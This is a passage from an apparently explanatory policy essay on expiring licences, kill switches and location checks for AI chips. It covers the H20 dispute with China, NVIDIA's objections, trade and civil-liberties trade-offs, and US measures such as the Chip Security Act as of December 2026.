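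How much the delay helps depends on the length of the licence. With daily licences, the hospitals would have less than a day before their licences ran out. The issuer could also refuse to renew unless the hospitals installed firmware that reported what their chips were doing. Someone with a kill switch could make the same demand, but a licence that requires a minimum firmware version applies it to every chip automatically.

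If the issuer goes out of business, every licensed chip eventually stops, even though nobody wants it to, because nobody is left to sign new licences. A chip with only a kill switch would keep running, since stopping it requires a command. The issuer could prepare by signing one unlimited licence for each chip and leaving these files with a trustee, who would release them if the issuer closed. This works only for licences tied to device IDs, because nobody can predict a nonce. It is also dangerous, because anyone who copied the files could free the chips from expiry and from every later firmware requirement. It seems safer to have several signers, any few of whom can together issue a licence.

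If the issuer refuses to renew a customer's licence, the effect is the same as a delayed kill switch. Most objections to kill switches also apply to licences, except those that depend on the mechanism being secret or on someone being able to send the chip a command.

### China's questions about the H20

The dispute became public at the end of July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, met NVIDIA over what it called serious security issues in the H20, a chip that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. According to *Nvidia warns of disaster*, the regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips contained location tracking and a means of remote shutdown. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the regulator also demanded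 documents about the alleged backdoor.

NVIDIA replied in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement by its chief security officer, David Reber. It denies that NVIDIA's chips have any of these and argues that they never should. The statement was also aimed at Washington, where members of Congress had introduced a bill in May to require location checks on exported chips. The bill gave Chinese buyers some reason to worry about future chips, whether or not the H20 had a backdoor or kill switch.

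A chip with a disclosed licence check would partly confirm the regulator's fear, since a foreign issuer could make it stop working. Disclosure would remove the complaint about secrecy, but a suspicious buyer would also want to know whether the chip had other, hidden checks. Outside audits and taking apart sample chips, which Petrie suggests for other reasons, would help, but they probably wouldn't reassure a government that distrusts both the manufacturer and the auditors.

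### Would a licence make chips less secure?

NVIDIA's main technical objection is that kill switches and backdoors create single points of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". This is a very persuasive objection to a kill switch, because someone who stole the key that authorises shutdown commands could turn off connected chips worldwide.

Someone who stole a licence-signing key could instead keep chips running after their licences expired, which would harm the issuer much more than the operators. But the issuer is a single point of failure. If operators renewed seven-day licences after two-thirds of the term and an attacker knocked the issuer's computers offline, the first chips would stop a little over two days later.

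NVIDIA's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the American government introduced in 1993. The government could unlock users' messages through a system of stored keys. NVIDIA argues that this created central weaknesses for adversaries to exploit and that researchers found fundamental flaws. The comparison is only partly fair, because a licence issuer's key doesn't unlock anybody's data. One well-known flaw, which the researcher Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. That is closer to an operator getting round a licence check than to a hacker breaking into a customer's machine. NVIDIA argues more convincingly that the mere existence of government access reduced users' trust, and a chip licence could do that too.

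NVIDIA also lists uses of its processors, including medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. It would be reckless to let a missed renewal shut any of these down. Licensing proposals mostly cover data-centre chips, not the processors inside scanners. But a hospital may send its scans to a data centre for analysis, so limiting the rule to data centres reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

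Some critics object even to checks that can't stop a chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that building location checks into American chips could compromise the systems they power and affect allied countries that depend on them. A licence check also adds code, which could contain new flaws, but it doesn't need a new outside connection because a licence can arrive on a memory stick. The risk therefore depends on the design. A small check that accepts only short signed files is much easier to secure than a service that constantly exchanges messages with a distant server.

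NVIDIA accepts software that monitors and updates chips if the customer knows about it and consents. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car. A chip licence is closer to a car that needs a new code from the dealer every month. The driver knows when the current code runs out, but the dealer can still refuse to provide the next one. A chip licence that forces updates could not meet NVIDIA's standard of user control, because operators who could switch off the check would do so whenever they didn't want an update.

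### More sales or fewer?

Supporters argue that controls on the chip itself would let governments relax export controls. If an issuer could cut off smuggled chips, as CNAS proposes, governments could allow more sales to countries where smuggling is common. Otherwise, they may block all sales to those countries, including sales to honest buyers.

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, makes a similar case for location checks. It argues that without them, the Bureau of Industry and Security must either restrict exports broadly, which pushes buyers towards Chinese chips, or approve more exports and accept large-scale smuggling. Location checks, it says, would let American companies sell more. The same argument could support licences, especially if the issuer can stop a chip it knows was smuggled.

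But buyers may not want a chip that another government can stop. NVIDIA warns that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". Large sums are at stake. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that NVIDIA earned $2.4 billion from selling less advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026, although the company has told investors not to expect revenue from that market.

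A little evidence comes from a seller affected by the new rules. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with customers in Malaysia. Rudometkin complained that customers who had already passed background checks now face another layer of compliance. But the company would gladly promise to install NVIDIA's tracking software if that helped it get sales approved.

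This supports the idea that sellers will accept controls in return for access to chips, but it is only one company's statement about software that just tracks chips. A buyer might tolerate tracking and still refuse a chip that needs a foreign government's permission every month. The argument for wider sales seems strongest where the buyer would otherwise get no American chips. A buyer who can already get chips without expiring licences would be worse off switching, and would probably want a lower price or a long guarantee of renewal.

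Industry groups have also questioned whether chip tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, said NVIDIA's representatives privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for confirmation. Even if Foster is right, that only shows tracking is feasible, and nobody has shown that a licence check can run reliably on 100,000 AI chips.

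### State power over computing

The civil-liberties objection would remain even if the technology worked perfectly. An ordinary export control gives a government little power over chips that a customer already has, but an expiring licence gives it power over a chip for the chip's whole life. A government could use that power against a newspaper, a university or a political party by refusing to renew the chip licences of the company that rents them computers.

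Supporters can reply that governments already regulate how people use some chips after buying them. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires export licences for some shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) explains that an operator may also need a licence before it starts using chips already on site to serve such a company.

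But the two are enforced differently. Someone accused of breaking the Commerce rule can keep the machines running while contesting the accusation, unless the authorities take further action. With a chip licence, the machines stop before the dispute is heard, so an operator may win its appeal six months later but have lost most of its customers by then.

An issuer could reduce this problem by publishing its reasons for refusing renewals, giving notice, and continuing to sign short licences until an independent body has heard the appeal. It would need exceptions for stolen chips and real emergencies. These protections matter more when licences are short, because a weekly licence, unlike a 90-day one, leaves almost no time for a hearing. Continued renewal also gives a dishonest operator more time, so the appeal body would have to work quickly. If the dispute was not about the new firmware, the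 issuer could still require it during the appeal.

Sharing the signing power among several states, or giving chips a generous baseline ruleset, would also limit what one government could do to a customer.

### What American law required in December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, no American measure in force or close to passing requires expiring licences or forced firmware updates for AI chips. The main measures deal with where chips are and who uses them.

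| Measure | Status | Location or inventory checks | Expiring chip licences | Forced firmware updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Cleared for the final defence bill, but not yet law | Yes, for exported chips | No | No |
| Commerce Department rule of 19 November | In force | No, it requires export licences | No | No |
| NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence requirement | Company policy for some overseas customers | Yes | No | None announced |
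| Foster's planned bill | Not yet introduced | Not known | Licences to operate, but no known expiry rule | Not known |

The original version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have made the Commerce Department require location verification on covered chips within 180 days of enactment. A House committee approved an amended version 42–0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

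In June, the bill's Republican sponsor in the House offered a longer text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) gives the department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips, so that the department can check whether anyone has illegally diverted them to countries of concern. The mechanism could be a site inspection, a location signal from the chip, or a regular statement from an approved company that it still has all its chips. A person makes this statement, which the bill calls an attestation, and no chip has to sign anything, so some operators might comply without changing their firmware.

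The June text also has a clause on kill switches. Under it, nothing in the text directs the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's "capability or functionality", such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. An expired licence hinders a chip's functionality, so the clause covers chip licences whether or not anyone calls them kill switches.

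However, the clause doesn't clearly forbid the department to require such a mechanism. It only stops anyone from reading the Act as an order to do so. The Act also tells the department to study ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips. The first study is due within two years, and the department may require improved mechanisms within two years of finishing a study. If the Act became law in December 2026, the first of these requirements could come as late as the end of 2030. A future administration might argue that this power covers expiring licences. Chipmakers would presumably answer that Congress had shown it didn't want them, and a court might have to decide.

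The June text also doesn't apply to chips in the United States, so it couldn't force a developer there to update anything. It doesn't require location mechanisms that need physical changes to hardware, so it is poorly suited to requiring Petrie's built-in security blocks. It does let the department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and an issuer would need much the same record to decide which licences to renew.

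The Chip Security Act came close to passing in early December. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate version of the defence bill included the act, while the House version had no comparable chip provisions. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put the act in the combined version. Eastland reports that the act had changed little, and describes a requirement for location tracking or inventory monitoring. Congress still had to pass the whole package, as it has every year for half a century.

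Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, has a confusingly similar purpose but covers AI systems rather than chips. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### What location checks can do

A chip can give evidence of its location by answering a message from a server in a known place. The server sends a random number, the chip signs it with its private key, and the server measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most:

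300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km away

All of China is farther than that from Kuala Lumpur, so a quick enough answer to a server there would show that the chip wasn't in China. An operator can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. The main way to cheat is to extract the chip's private key and leave another machine in Malaysia to answer for it.

According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September 2026 that this kind of check was also the cheapest of the options in the bill. But it needs a connection, so an air-gapped site would have to rely on inspections or company statements. A missing answer is also ambiguous, since the chip might be broken, switched off or in China.

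A location check doesn't stop a chip that fails it. Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026), in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*, report that chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. The government might then refuse that buyer more chips or prosecute someone, but the missing chips could keep running on any firmware. A licence issuer could close this gap by requiring a recent location check for each renewal. That would make the tracking system quite close to the kill switch that NVIDIA opposes.

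NVIDIA's own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, does much less than this. It uses an open-source program on the customer's servers to collect data and send it to an NVIDIA cloud service, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The program can read data from the chip but not change its settings. It works with the H100's generation and the two after it, but only the newer two support its cryptographic attestation. NVIDIA hasn't explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits. An air-gapped site couldn't use the service in this form.

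TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA now requires some overseas cloud companies to use the software but has disclosed no penalties for refusing. NVIDIA could presumably stop supplying a customer, which would matter a great deal to a growing cloud company but not to a smuggler. The policy doesn't contradict NVIDIA's 2025 statement about kill switches, since the software can't disable a chip. But the company had defended monitoring tools as optional software under the user's control, and it now requires these customers to use one.

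Foster told MIT Technology Review that in 2027 he would introduce a bill requiring licences to operate advanced AI chips. Each chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect. Of these measures, his proposal comes closest to a chip licence. He has not published the bill's text, so it isn't clear whether the licences would expire, who would sign them or whether they could set a minimum firmware version. If "connect" means connecting to a network, the bill would also need a separate rule for air-gapped sites, where a chip could do all its work without connecting to anything outside.
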